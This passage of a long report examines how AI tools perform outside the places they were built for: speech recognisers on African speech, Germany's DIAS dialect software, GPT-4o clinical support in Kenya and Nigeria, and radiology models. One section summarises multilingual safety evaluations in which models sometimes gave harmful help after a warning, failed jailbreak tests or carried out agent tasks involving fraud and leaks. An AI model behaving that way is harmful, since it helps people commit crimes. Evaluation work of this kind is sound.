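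They suggest instead measuring whether farmers change their decisions, which needs less data. This makes sense for a forecast that has already passed a local check and that farmers understand. For an untested app or chatbot, a change in behaviour shows only that farmers trusted it, and bad advice does more damage when farmers follow it.

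## Speech recognition across accents and languages

The farm advice services in Kenya and Bihar first turn a farmer's speech into text, and the language model answers that text even if it doesn't match what the farmer said. Doctors who dictate notes and banks that take spoken commands also depend on speech recognition. Speech recognisers now make very few mistakes on recordings of American audiobooks, but many more on African names and on conversations that mix languages.

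### From sound to text

A microphone turns speech into a string of numbers, often 16,000 per second. The recogniser cuts the string into short slices and measures how much energy each slice has at different pitches. A neural network, trained on recordings with written transcripts, then estimates which letters or parts of words these patterns stand for. Many recognisers also use the preceding words to estimate how likely each word is, which is how they choose between "their" and "there".

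An accent can cause errors even when the recording is clear. If a speaker pronounces "fill" with the vowel that Americans use in "feel", a model trained on American speech will tend to write "feel". This is relation shift, because the same sound stands for a different word. Background noise is closer to input shift, since it hides sounds that the model would otherwise recognise.

Speech recognisers get local names wrong because they favour words common in their training data. Olatunji, Afonja and colleagues (2023) report in *AfriSpeech-200* that recognisers transcribed "Lauren" and "Bryan" very well but failed on "Ogochukwu" and "Uwimana". Switching languages mid-sentence causes a similar problem, because recognisers treat an English word as unlikely in a Kinyarwanda sentence.

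### Word error rate

Researchers usually score a recogniser by comparing its text with a careful human transcript:

word error rate = (wrong words + missing words + added words) ÷ words in the human transcript

The rate can exceed 100%, because a recogniser can add any number of words that nobody said.

Suppose a doctor dictates this 20-word instruction: "Stop the old tablets and give the child fifteen milligrams of the new syrup twice a day for five days." One recogniser writes "fifty" for "fifteen" and gets everything else right. Its word error rate is 5%, but the dose it records is more than three times what the doctor ordered. A second recogniser drops "the" three times and writes "tablet" for "tablets". Its error rate is 20%, but any nurse would understand the instruction. In a 200-word note, the wrong dose alone would give an error rate of only 0.5%.

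Drug names have little effect on the error rate because they are rare even in medical speech. *Performant ASR Models for Medical Entities in Accented Speech* (2024) lists 276 drug names in the AfriSpeech test recordings, fewer than one for every ten clips the study analysed.

In some African languages, word error rate can also make a speech recogniser look worse than it is. Chen, Adeleke and Downey (2026), in *Linguistically Informed Evaluation of Multilingual ASR for African Languages*, found a word error rate of 78.8% in Yoruba. When they scored the smaller features that make up each sound, such as whether the vocal cords vibrate, only 15.1% were wrong. Many of the wrong words were therefore close to the right ones, although a mistake in the pitch of a syllable can still turn one Yoruba word into another.

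### African-accented English

Olatunji and colleagues collected 200 hours of English speech for AfriSpeech-200 from 2,463 speakers with 120 accents. Nearly all lived in 11 African countries, about 80% in Nigeria. They read aloud from news stories, Wikipedia and medical texts, many of which the researchers had rewritten to include African names.

A model trained only on audiobooks got 5.1% of words wrong on LibriSpeech, a standard test of English audiobook recordings, and about 61% wrong on AfriSpeech. OpenAI's Whisper-medium, trained on 680,000 hours of varied recordings, got about 33% wrong on AfriSpeech. The medical speech recognisers sold by Amazon and Google both got more than half the words wrong on AfriSpeech's clinical recordings.

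*AfriSpeech-MultiBench* (Ashungafac, Sanni and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 newer systems on these and other African recordings. The table gives word error rates for five of those systems. AMI is a standard test made from recorded meetings, and a dash marks a missing result.

| System | LibriSpeech (read) | AMI (meetings) | African English (read) | African English (dialogues) | African names |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
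| Nvidia Parakeet 0.6B | 1.7% | 11.2% | 30.2% | 11.2% | 65.6% |
| OpenAI Whisper-large-v3 | 2.0% | 16.0% | 26.5% | 13.5% | 73.1% |
| IBM Granite | 1.6% | 10.2% | 34.4% | 99.6% | 79.0% |
| Google Gemini 2.5 Flash | – | – | 26.5% | 12.5% | 67.4% |
| Intron Sahara V2 | – | – | 11.8% | 12.0% | 12.4% |

On read speech, Whisper got 2% of words wrong on LibriSpeech and about 25% on the African recordings. Accent can't account for all of that difference, because the African speakers were reading medical terms and local names that would also be hard to transcribe in an American accent. In conversation, the gap disappears for some systems. Whisper made slightly fewer errors on the African dialogues than on the AMI meetings, and Parakeet did about equally well on both. But Whisper got 31.8% of words wrong in simulated consultations between Nigerian doctors and patients, so error rates on one set of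 dialogues don't reliably predict error rates on another.

Granite's 99.6% error rate on the dialogues is probably due to the length of the recordings rather than the speakers' accents. The dialogues last about eight minutes each, and the researchers generally gave the systems whole recordings. Granite's error rate was 20.7% on parliamentary debates from four African countries, which were cut into clips of about 16 seconds. A buyer who saw only the 99.6% figure might blame African speech for a fault that shorter clips would largely fix.

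On names, every system except Intron's two models got at least 60% of the words wrong. All but one of the 19 systems also produced text from recordings in which nobody spoke.

The exception was Sahara V2, which also had the lowest error rate in most of the tests. The researchers work for Intron, which makes the model and supplied the AfriSpeech recordings. Only 7% of the full AfriSpeech collection is public, so Sahara may have been trained on very similar material. Five of Sahara V2's seven figures by country match its figures for different types of recording, in the same order, which looks like a copying error. The model's large lead on names probably reflects a real advantage, but a hospital should test the model on its own staff's speech.

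Whisper-large-v3 got about 27% of words wrong in recordings from Nigeria and Ghana and about 16% in recordings from Kenya and Uganda. These results are hard to compare across countries because the recordings from Nigeria, Ghana and Kenya include noisy parliamentary debates and the Ugandan ones do not.

Such gaps also occur within one country. In 2020, Koenecke and colleagues tested five American companies' recognisers on interviews with Black and white Americans, and found average error rates of 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers. According to Stanford Engineering's *Automated speech recognition systems often misinterpret black speakers*, the systems got at least half the words wrong in over 20% of Black speakers' samples, compared with under 2% of white speakers'.

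### Newer models and African languages

Progress on accented English since 2023 is difficult to measure because the studies scored transcripts differently. The 2025 study standardised numbers and filler words before scoring, which probably explains most of the drop in the error rate of Whisper's large model on LibriSpeech, from 16.7% in the 2023 study to 2.0% in the 2025 one. Within the 2025 study, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash was only slightly better than Gemini 2.0 Flash on read African English, with an error rate of 26.5% against 27.8%.

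Tests from 2026 have concentrated on African languages. *AfriVox-v2* (Awobade, Ashungafac and Olatunji, 2026), also from Intron, used unscripted speech in 14 languages. Gemini 3 Flash and the largest Omnilingual model tested each had an average word error rate of about 32%, compared with 24% for Sahara V2. In Swahili, all three had rates between 7% and 8%, lower than the 2025 systems' rates on English meetings. In Fulani, Gemini got 73% of words wrong and Sahara 35%, but the Fulani test had only 46 sentences.

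The Swahili result may be inflated. Several models did better on unscripted Swahili and Kinyarwanda than on those languages read aloud, although read speech is normally easier to transcribe. Awobade and colleagues suspect that some of the recordings, or very similar ones, were in the models' training data. To find faulty recordings, the researchers checked the clips on which their best-performing model had made unusually many errors. They listened before removing anything, but this method is still likely to favour that model.

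Speech that mixes languages remains much harder to recognize. *AfriSwitch* (2026) tested five systems on conversations in which speakers moved between an African language and English. The Omnilingual model got 60% of words wrong in Kinyarwanda conversations, compared with 10% in AfriVox-v2. The recordings differ in other ways, so language mixing may not explain the whole difference. Even the best system for each language got roughly a quarter to a half of the words wrong. Because English words are usually a minority, the overall rate can hide worse results on them. But progress has been quick. Between versions 2 and 2.5, the Sahara model's error rate fell from 56% to 31% in Kinyarwanda and from 50% to 25% in Amharic.

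Buyers no longer have to rely on Intron's comparisons. *PazaBench* (Muchai, Mwangi and colleagues, 2026), from Microsoft Research Africa, compares 52 models on 39 African languages. Like Intron, Microsoft sells speech recognition, but the test uses six public datasets, so others can repeat it.

### Adapting a recogniser to local speech

Olatunji and colleagues continued training Whisper-medium on 173 hours of AfriSpeech, which took one or two days on a single machine. The model's error rate on new speakers fell from about 33% to 21%. It also improved on accents that were missing from the added recordings, making 44% fewer errors on the 20 most common of these.

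The kind of recording mattered as much as the number of hours. Training only on general recordings raised the error rate on clinical speech from 39% to 53%, and training only on clinical recordings raised the error rate on general speech from 28% to 46%. The model trained on both did well on both, but its error rate on LibriSpeech rose from 17% to 42%, which hardly matters to a hospital in Lagos but would matter to a company that wanted one model for every country.

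Adapting a speech recognition model with mostly Nigerian recordings lowered the error rate from 33% to 22% for Yoruba speakers, but raised it from 14% to 21% for Afrikaans speakers and slightly for Zulu speakers. Some of these groups were small (49 test clips for Afrikaans), but a developer who adapts a model to "African English" should still check its accuracy for each accent separately.

Adapting a model with a similar amount of speech works less well when the language is new to it. For *Nufo*, Keli, Sanogo and colleagues (2026) assembled 174 hours of speech in Ewe, a West African language with few transcribed recordings, and used part of it to adapt the same Whisper model. The adapted model still got 38% of words wrong.

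### Dictation in African clinics

Olatunji and colleagues cite American studies in which dictation reduced the time doctors spent on notes by 19% to 92%. A doctor who has to correct every fourth word would probably lose most of that benefit. Skipping the corrections would be worse, and the researchers warn that wrong numbers, dates and names in medical records can endanger patients. Neither their study nor the 2025 one tracked how transcripts affected patients' treatment, so they can't show how often a wrong word changed a prescription.

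### Germany's dialect software

Since 2017, Germany's Federal Office for Migration and Refugees (BAMF) has used another kind of speech software, called DIAS, on tens of thousands of asylum seekers, mainly those without a valid passport. The applicant describes a picture over the phone for about two minutes. DIAS compares the sounds and sentence patterns in the recording with statistical models of five Arabic dialects, Dari and Farsi, without transcribing the words. It reports a probability for each language or dialect, such as 85% Gulf Arabic and 10% Levantine. An official then uses the report to prepare questions for the asylum interview.

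DIAS, the dialect recognition software used by Germany's Federal Office for Migration and Refugees, had a recognition rate for Arabic dialects of about 80% in 2017 and 87% in 2023, according to the German government's 2023 answer to members of parliament, *Einsatz von IT-Assistenzsystemen und Künstlicher Intelligenz im Bundesamt für Migration und Flüchtlinge*. Manzotti's *A European language detection software to determine asylum seekers' country of origin* gives a rate of 75% for the other languages in 2022. The government denies that DIAS has an "error rate", arguing that its results are only one hint among several.

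Even at 87% accuracy, many of the reports that contradict an applicant would be wrong. The office used DIAS 22,947 times in the first half of 2023, and 19% of the reports did not support the applicant's account. Suppose that 930 of every 1,000 applicants described their origin truthfully and 70 did not. If the software misjudged 13% of the truthful applicants and contradicted all 70 of the others, it would produce 121 false contradictions and 70 correct ones. The total of 191 matches the reported 19%, and nearly two-thirds of these contradictions would concern truthful applicants. This rough estimate assumes that every misjudged dialect contradicts the applicant's account and that real applicants are as easy to classify as the office's test recordings.

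Some people's speech may well be harder for dialect recognition software to classify. Juliane Beck's *Where Are You Really From?* (Verfassungsblog, 2026) points out that people from border regions often speak mixed dialects, and that living in other countries for years can change how someone talks. AlgorithmWatch's *The BAMF’s controversial dialect recognition software* quotes the linguist Mark Liberman, who directs the American centre that supplies most of the training data. He is not a specialist in Persian languages, but he said that drawing clear lines between spoken Iranian Persian, Dari and Pashto was "probably pretty much hopeless". Germany's Federal Office for Migration and Refugees (BAMF) stopped using its software, DIAS, for Pashto speakers in 2023, saying that it wanted to speed up their cases.

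Manzotti's more basic objection is that a dialect can indicate where someone grew up but not their nationality, which is a legal status. People on both sides of a border may speak the same way. The government partly accepts this. The Bundesregierung's *Einsatz der Dialekterkennungssoftware DIAS im Bundesamt für Migration und Flüchtlinge* (2026) describes the results as a basis for questions, not as confirmation of an applicant's origin. But the software's report is in the file before the interview begins, and the official may have little other evidence.

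DIAS is therefore better described as a weak tool for its purpose than as a transfer failure. Nobody has published a higher accuracy for it in another country, and even a perfect dialect recogniser would not establish nationality. Transfer may have made the results worse, since much of the training data came from an American archive, but only a test on real applicants could show by how much. The office expected evaluation results in 2018, but BAMF (2022) replied to an information request that an evaluation was still planned. A German university carried one out in 2024, and the results had not appeared by June 2026.

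The harm to applicants is equally hard to establish. AlgorithmWatch reports that DIAS has strongly influenced some asylum cases, while Beck found no court cases pending about it. The Bundesregierung's *Einsatz von IT-Assistenzsystemen im Bundesamt für Migration und Flüchtlinge* (2018) reports that 427 of 2,333 recorded results did not support the applicant. The government said it did not know how many negative results had led to a refusal of asylum.

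## General language models used outside the countries and languages they were tested in

Even when a speech recogniser transcribes a patient's question correctly, the language model that answers it can give advice suited to another country. A large language model learns to continue text by training on enormous amounts of it. A general one, such as OpenAI's GPT-4o, will answer questions on almost any subject, so nobody can validate it in advance for every use in every country. In 2025 and 2026 researchers published tests of such models in clinics in Kenya and Nigeria, and government institutes tested whether models refuse harmful requests in languages other than English.

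### An AI assistant in Nairobi

Penda Health runs 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Clinical officers, who have three years of training and a year's internship, see most patients. Penda's tool, AI Consult, sends an officer's notes to GPT-4o during the visit and shows a green, yellow or red signal. The officer has to acknowledge a red alert before continuing, but can ignore its advice.

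*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) studied nearly 40,000 visits to 15 of the clinics. Penda had randomly given half of the officers in each clinic access to the tool. A panel of 108 physicians, 29 of them from Kenya, read the notes from 5,666 randomly chosen visits without knowing which officers had used the tool. They scored each visit's history-taking, tests, diagnosis and treatment from 1 to 5, and a score of 1 or 2 counted as an error.

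Officers with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. They avoided about one treatment error in every 14 visits, which implies that the share of visits with such an error fell from roughly 55% to 48%. OpenAI paid for the study, chose the physicians and took part in the analysis.

Penda had done a lot of work to adapt the tool to its clinics before these results. It added a summary of the relevant clinical guidelines and details about its clinics to the model's instructions. Early versions raised red alerts for so many gaps in patients' histories that Penda loosened the threshold. Penda also stopped the tool from recommending tests the clinics didn't have, and engineers had to speed it up when heavy use slowed its answers.

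Even then, officers at first left almost as many red alerts unresolved as colleagues who couldn't see the alerts because Penda ran the tool silently on their visits for comparison. The officers left fewer unresolved after Penda coached them and showed them how they compared with their peers. A clinic that only gave its staff a general chatbot would have no good reason to expect the same improvement.

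### Better notes and similar recoveries

In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients seen by officers with the tool said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of other patients, a difference that could be due to chance. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, a trial published in June 2026, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues randomly assigned 103 officers at Penda's clinics to work with or without the tool and followed their patients for 14 days. Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) whose officers had the tool and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) whose officers did not.

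After adjusting for differences between clinics and officers, the researchers estimated that the tool lowered the odds of failure by 23%, with an uncertainty range from 45% lower to 8% higher. The raw and adjusted figures point in opposite directions, which shows that 196 failures are too few to settle whether the tool helps. A large benefit is unlikely, but a small one remains possible. Detecting a modest change in deaths and hospital admissions would take more than 100,000 patients.

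Reviewers again preferred the notes written with the tool, and the odds that they judged a treatment plan appropriate were 71% higher with it. But feverish patients received antibiotics about as often with the tool (76%) as without it (79%). Officers fully followed the advice in only a fifth of the red alerts that experts checked. Penda audits its clinics regularly, so the tool may have had less to improve than it would in a weaker system.

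An average can hide an important benefit to a few patients. WNYC's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* describes an officer who credits the tool with helping her catch an infant's heart defect.

Advice that usually matches local guidelines can still sometimes be harmful. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), physicians reviewed 1,469 records from 2024, when Penda was using an earlier version of the tool. The advice on managing patients matched local guidelines in 99% of cases, but the reviewers found an actively harmful recommendation in 115 (7.8%). Officers kept 67 of these recommendations in their final notes. In 118 other cases, the tool led an officer to remove a risk from the original notes.

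Penda's own staff had earlier checked 100 cases and found no unsafe advice. If 7.8% of all cases contained harmful advice, a random sample of 100 would contain none about once in 3,000 tries, so the two groups of reviewers probably applied different standards, unless the tool had changed in between. Neither group tracked what happened to the patients, so the 67 cases are not documented injuries. In the later trial, experts judged 4.2% of 1,000 red alerts unsafe or inappropriate to some degree, but attributed no death or hospital admission to the tool.

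### The same patients on paper and in person

*Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026), a study in Kano, Nigeria, suggests why better notes might not lead to better care. Community health workers wrote a care plan, read a language model's feedback and revised the plan. A physician then examined and treated the same patient, and later judged both versions of the plan without being told which was which.

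The health workers changed their prescriptions for 54% of patients, and in 95% of visits they said the model had helped them provide better care. However, the physicians found an error in 64% of the original plans and 63% of the revised ones.

Academic doctors who had never met the patients saw more improvement in the revised plans than the physicians did. They read the notes of 59 patients, chosen mostly because the physicians had rated the original plan as very harmful or the two plans as very different. They found errors in 63% of the original plans and 48% of the revised ones. For the same 59 patients, the physicians' ratings improved by only about four points, which could be chance.

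Much of the disagreement concerned high blood pressure. The academics had more training and may have been better judges of its long-term risks, but the physicians had spoken to the patients and may have doubted they would keep up treatment. Korom and colleagues' panel also worked only from notes, so part of the improvement in Nairobi may have been better record-keeping.

### Written questions in Rwanda and Pakistan

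The models have done much better when tested on written questions. In *Large language models for frontline healthcare support in low-resource settings* (Rutunda, Williams and colleagues, 2026), 101 Rwandan community health workers recorded questions from their work. Local clinicians and five language models answered them, and experts scored a sample of the answers out of 5. Google's Gemini-2-Flash averaged about 4.5, 0.83 points above local general practitioners.

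When the questions were in Kinyarwanda instead of English, four of the models scored an average of 0.15 points lower but still outscored the clinicians. The fifth, a medical model called Meditron, produced unusable answers.

The evaluators seemed to favour the models' longer, more structured answers. Nurses had also rejected 1,534 of the 7,143 questions, some because they lacked the information a clinician would need, and linguists had corrected the transcripts. Like the eye-disease studies that left out unreadable photographs, the test therefore provides little evidence of how the models would handle the messier questions a real service would receive.

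LUMS, a university in Pakistan, reports a randomised trial of 58 doctors. Those using GPT-4o averaged 71% on a test of diagnostic reasoning, against 43% for those using conventional resources. The trial's registration, *Diagnostic Reasoning With and Without AI Support* (Akhtar, 2025), required at least ten hours of training with the model beforehand. Neither this trial nor the Rwandan study measured patients' health. The Kenyan studies did, and neither found a clear change in recovery.

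### A fever with and without malaria

The correct answer to a medical question depends partly on where the patient is. Suppose a health worker asks a language model about a four-year-old who has had a fever for two days, with no cough or rash. Where there is no malaria and the child hasn't travelled, a reasonable answer might be to rest, drink and come back if the fever lasts another day. In a malarial district the same advice could be fatal, because malaria can kill a young child quickly.

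The table compares three policies for 1,000 such children. The middle column uses the share of patients who tested positive in the Kano study, which took place in the dry season. The test is assumed to have a sensitivity and specificity of 95%.

| Per 1,000 children with fever | Malarial district | Kano's dry-season rate | No local malaria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Children with malaria | 400 | 26 | 0 |
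| Malaria untreated if all go home to rest | 400 | 26 | 0 |
| Needless treatment if all get malaria drugs | 600 | 974 | 1,000 |
| Malaria missed if staff test everyone | 20 | 1 | 0 |
| Needless treatment if staff test everyone | 30 | 49 | 50 |

Testing everyone is the best policy in the first column, but in the last it wastes 1,000 tests, and it is more useful to ask about travel. If the clinic has run out of tests, a guideline for the malarial district may recommend treating on suspicion, which would be bad advice elsewhere. If the mother says the child "has malaria" in a place where people use that word for any fever, a model that treats it as a diagnosis will be misled. This is relation shift, because the word is weaker evidence of the disease there.

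The right answer can change with the season, even within one city. In Kano, health workers ordered malaria tests for 54% of patients, although only 2.6% had a positive result. The model's feedback reduced the share tested to 50%. The physicians tested 24%, though they missed a few more cases.

Abaluck and colleagues also gave the model the physicians' descriptions of the patients instead of the health workers'. Its suggestions about laboratory tests moved closer to the physicians' decisions. But it still made more than one suggestion per patient that would have moved the plan further from the physician's, so poor notes explain only part of the problem.

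### American and African medical exams

Developers often test language models' medical knowledge with questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. Olatunji, Nimo and colleagues (2024) assembled an African alternative, *AfriMed-QA*. According to *KGARevion* (2024), it has 15,275 questions and answers from more than 500 contributors in 16 countries, covering 32 specialties. *QuarkMed Medical Foundation Model Technical Report* (2025) lists AfriMed-QA scores from 67% to 86%.

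Rutunda and colleagues report that models have performed differently on the African and American questions, and suggest that differences in diseases, symptoms and health services partly explain this. For example, an American question about malaria might mention a recent trip to Africa. A model that relies on that clue could overlook malaria in a Nigerian patient who has not travelled. But one set of questions may also be harder or have more mistakes in its answer key. To isolate the effect of place, researchers would need pairs of questions that differ only in where the patient lives.

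The African test could also become less reliable with age. *KGARevion* argues that the answers could not have been in its model's training data, which ended before the test came out. That argument doesn't apply to newer models trained on later data.

Even a well-made local exam leaves out much of what Penda had to fix, because multiple-choice questions supply the relevant facts and a short list of answers. Clinic staff have to gather the facts themselves and work with whatever tests and drugs they have.

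### Safeguards in ten languages

Developers train models to refuse requests for help with crimes and other harmful acts, but refusals learned mainly in English may be less reliable in other languages. An international network of government AI safety institutes examined this in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026). They tested two models with public weights, Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2, in English, Cantonese, Farsi, French, Japanese, Korean, Malay, Mandarin, Swahili and Telugu.

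Researchers tested two models, which their report doesn't name, on more than 6,000 translated prompts about privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaking (trying to get around a model's safeguards). People who knew each language judged whether the responses were acceptable. On average, 85% of one model's responses were acceptable, compared with 74% of the other's. Results in other languages were generally slightly worse than in English, but stayed within about 10 to 15% of the English results.

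The two models were weakest at resisting jailbreaks. In Japanese, Korean and Swahili, at least one of them responded acceptably only about half the time. English was not the safest language on privacy, where it scored about 8% below the best-scoring language with one model and 14% below with the other. In Swahili, the two models differed by as much as 31 percentage points on the same type of harm, so a Kenyan buyer would learn little from an average across models.

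Translation can also change the correct answer. One prompt concerned copyright in T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*. The Canadian team, which graded the Cantonese responses, noted that the poem has been out of copyright in Canada since 2016, so a response that would help someone break the law elsewhere could be harmless there.

### The newest round, with AI agents

The network had published three joint tests by the time *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) appeared in November. The most recent, *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), tested agents, which are models that can use software tools for tasks such as sending an email or moving money. Two unnamed models each attempted 156 tasks in English and eight other languages, involving fraud or leaks of sensitive information. The test added Hindi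 and dropped Cantonese and Malay.

The larger model passed between 33% and 57% of the tasks, depending on the language, and the smaller one between 14% and 35%. English had a slightly higher pass rate overall, but only because of the larger model's results. With 156 tasks and a single run, each of the larger model's pass rates has a margin of error of about plus or minus eight points, so many of the differences between languages could be due to chance.

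Not every failure counted in these pass rates was harmful. An agent also failed if it refused an innocent request or couldn't complete it, and in English about 30% of the innocent tasks failed for technical reasons. Mistakes in translating the tools caused some failures too. The results are therefore better evidence that agents are hard to test across languages than of how much more dangerous agents are in a particular language.

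Kenya's institute wrote ten fraud tasks and graded the Swahili results. But Singapore and the United Kingdom led the testing, and Adan and colleagues found no record of Kenya running the models itself. Local experts who contribute to a test may therefore lack the means to repeat it when a new model comes out.

### When the grader is also a model

Checking thousands of responses by hand is slow, so developers often use another language model to grade them. In the first of these multilingual tests, the automated grader's ratings differed from human ratings on 18.9% of the Japanese responses, 15.0% of the Telugu ones and 10.6% of the Mandarin ones, but on fewer than 5% in four of the ten languages. The most common source of disagreement was responses that opened with a warning but then gave harmful information, which the grader often accepted.

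An error of this kind can hide a difference between languages. Suppose people accept 80 of 100 English responses and 65 of 100 in another language. In English, the automated grader wrongly accepts two bad responses and wrongly rejects two good ones, so its total is also 80. In the other language, it wrongly accepts 15 and wrongly rejects one, so its total is 79, and the real gap of 15 points appears as a gap of one.

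Agents were harder to grade. One automated grader disagreed with human graders on 15% to 36% of tasks, depending on the language, and the other on 23% to 41%. Disagreement was usually highest in Telugu, Hindi and Swahili. Both automated graders tended to be too lenient, but in Mandarin they were stricter than the human graders, so no single correction would work for every language.

People also disagreed about some of these cases, such as whether an agent may send a patient's details to a doctor without removing the name. Still, comparing an automated grader with local speakers on a sample of responses would show how much to trust it in that language. Automated grading can also distort medical results. Treatment errors fell by 22% in GPT-4.1's review of the Nairobi visits, but by 13% in the physicians' review.

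### Newer models

None of these clinical studies tested a model released in 2026. The Kenyan trial used GPT-4o, and OpenAI reports that o3, a later model released in 2025, scored twice as high on HealthBench, the company's own health test. Agweyu and colleagues expect newer models to reason better and describe their results as a benchmark for one point in time. No one knows whether such models would also help more patients recover.

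The 2026 models have improved most clearly at transcribing African speech, especially Swahili. In written Kinyarwanda, the loss was already small with the best models in the Rwandan study. Progress on safeguards is harder to judge because the network has not published a repeat of either multilingual test on newer models. *Scaling Multilingual Safety and Reasoning Evaluation through Reasoning-Guided Translation* (October 2026) still describes safety research as disproportionately focused on English.

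## What the cases share, and whether the border is the cause

Many of the systems described so far did worse in a new country, but the patients, equipment, year or definition of a case usually changed too. The table separates these changes as far as the evidence allows. "Ranking" means the system put people in the wrong order or chose the wrong answer. "Threshold" means its scores were too high or too low for the cut-off in use.

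| System and place | What changed | What failed | What helped | Evidence of injury |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's eye screening, Thailand | Lighting, cameras, distance to specialists | Service | A different referral rule | None reported |
| TB software, Vietnam and Madagascar | Level of the scores | Threshold | A higher threshold | None reported |
| TB software, Tanzania | Fewer bacteria per patient, more HIV and old scars | Threshold and ranking | A lower threshold, with many more tests | None reported |
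| Phone-based wealth models, Rwanda and Afghanistan | Phone habits, phone company, survey | Ranking | A model trained locally | None reported |
| Psychometric credit scores, Africa to Peru | Borrowers, meaning of some answers | Ranking, in part | No tested repair | Some credit records worsened, cause unclear |
| Maize yield models, five African countries | Average yields, perhaps soil and fertiliser | Level of predictions, perhaps ranking | No tested repair | None reported |
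| Leaf diagnosis, several countries | Cameras, backgrounds, fields | Ranking | Labelled photographs from the new fields | None reported |
| Weather models, India | The task (dating the monsoon) | Forecasts beyond one week | Local rain records | None reported |
| Speech recognition, Africa | Accents, names, mixed languages | Ranking (wrong words) | Training on local speech | None reported |
| AI Consult, Nairobi | Guidelines, available tests, staff habits | Service | Local guidelines, fewer alerts, coaching | None traced to the tool |

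No researcher has traced an injury to any of these moves. That is weak reassurance, because most of the studies examined only the system's output and did not follow patients. The later Nairobi trial did follow patients, but it was too small to determine whether such a move causes injuries.

Almost every repair to a model required data on local outcomes, such as sputum results, household surveys, transcripts or rain-gauge records. The amount needed varied widely. Ten labelled photographs of each condition improved leaf diagnosis considerably, while WHO's example of a threshold study enrols 1,600 people. The eye clinics in Thailand are the exception, because changing the referral rule required no new data about the model.

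### Physical signs and human habits

Systems that read physical signs of disease mostly kept their ranking, and systems that interpreted habits or speech mostly lost some of it. One experiment found a similar divide among models that read the same chest X-rays for different purposes. In *Lost in Translation*, Bachina, Garin and colleagues trained models on American X-rays to identify a patient's sex, age or race, then tested them on seven collections from Brazil, China, India, Japan, Spain and Vietnam. The sex models had a weighted AUC above 0.98 in the United States and above 0.90 on most foreign collections. The age models stayed above 0.80 on most of them. The race models did well on American X-rays, but abroad their predictions were far from the census figures. Census figures are only a rough guide to a hospital's patients, although in the four Asian countries over 99% of people would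 count as "Asian" in an American census.

Models that detect Parkinson's disease show a similar pattern. The review *Machine Learning for Parkinson’s Disease Biomarkers* lists a brain-scan model whose accuracy was 96.4% on its original data and 98.2% at a hospital in Jammu, India. A handwriting model fell from about 82% to between 38% and 65% when tested on a language missing from its training data. But a model using fluid samples also got worse at a new site, with its AUC falling from 0.83 to 0.72, so relying on a physical measurement doesn't guarantee that a model will perform as well elsewhere.

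Leaf photographs are a clearer exception. They record physical symptoms, yet models trained on them often failed on photographs from other fields. The training photographs came from a narrow range of cameras, backgrounds and plants, whereas some of the more successful systems had been trained on data from the places where they were later used. Google trained its eye software partly on Indian photographs before its use in India, and the weather models' training data covered the whole world. Some systems that appeared to transfer well may therefore have done so as much because their training data was broad as because what they measure is stable.

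### How much accuracy radiology software loses elsewhere

A handful of well-known cases can't show how common such losses are. Radiology has better figures, because reviewers have compared many algorithms' results on data from the original hospitals with their results on data from elsewhere.

Yu, Mohajer and Eng (2022) made this comparison for 86 algorithms in *External Validation of Deep Learning Algorithms for Radiologic Diagnosis*. Of these, 21 (24%) lost at least 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1. Pearson reports in *Most imaging AI algorithms perform unimpressively in external validation exercises* that 70 of the 86 lost some accuracy and that 42 had at least a modest loss.

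Other reviews have found losses of a similar size. In *Radiology artificial intelligence*, accuracy fell by 6% on average across 77 studies, with results ranging from a 4% improvement to a 44% loss. The drop was larger than 10% in 17 of the studies (22%). *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology* (Suleman, Mursaleen and colleagues, 2025) found a median AUC loss of about 0.03, but from only six studies.

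Suleman and colleagues also describe a model for neck fractures that was tested on older patients. Its sensitivity was 85% on the original data and 86% on the new data, but its specificity fell from 94% to 70%. A hospital that looked only at missed fractures would not have noticed the drop. The researchers say performance was consistently lower on outside data, but their table shows specificity rising in two of the six studies.

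These averages may be too low or too high. Yu and colleagues warn that outside datasets were typically smaller, that researchers may not have published every result, and that an improvement on outside data can mean the images were unrepresentative. Pearson's example is a public collection of breast ultrasounds that consisted of very straightforward cases.

The reviews also cannot show how much crossing a border adds to the loss in performance, because an outside dataset may come from another continent or from another hospital in the same city. Yu and colleagues found no study characteristic associated with the size of the loss.

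### Three American hospital systems

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (2018), Zech, Badgeley and colleagues looked for losses in performance within one country. They trained models on chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the clinical centre of the National Institutes of Health, then tested them on X-rays from both places and from Indiana.

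On Mount Sinai's X-rays, the Mount Sinai model had an AUC of 0.802 and the NIH model 0.695. On the NIH X-rays, the NIH model had an AUC of 0.750 and the Mount Sinai model 0.717. Neither model did clearly worse in Indiana than at its own site, but Indiana had only 39 cases of pneumonia, so the test could easily have missed a drop in performance.

A model trained on both hospitals' X-rays seemed much better, with an AUC of 0.931 on a mixture of new X-rays from the two hospitals, but its AUC fell to 0.815 in Indiana. Most of that fall occurred because the difference in pneumonia rates between the two hospitals inflated the first score. At Mount Sinai 34.2% of X-rays were positive for pneumonia, compared with 1.2% at the NIH, so a model that only identified the hospital would have had an AUC of 0.861 on the mixture. Another network identified the hospital correctly for over 99.9% of these X-rays,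 partly by recognising the metal markers that technicians place in a corner of the picture.

That clue is useless within a single hospital. The combined model's AUC was 0.805 at Mount Sinai alone and 0.733 at the NIH alone, so it did no better at either hospital than in Indiana. The maize models had a similar advantage in their random split.

Learning to recognise hospitals may also have made the model worse at recognising pneumonia. To test this, the researchers built training sets that differed only in how common pneumonia was at each hospital.

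| Pneumonia in the training data | AUC on the two hospitals' X-rays | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 5% at each hospital | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9.9% at Mount Sinai, 0.1% at the NIH | 0.899 | 0.641 |

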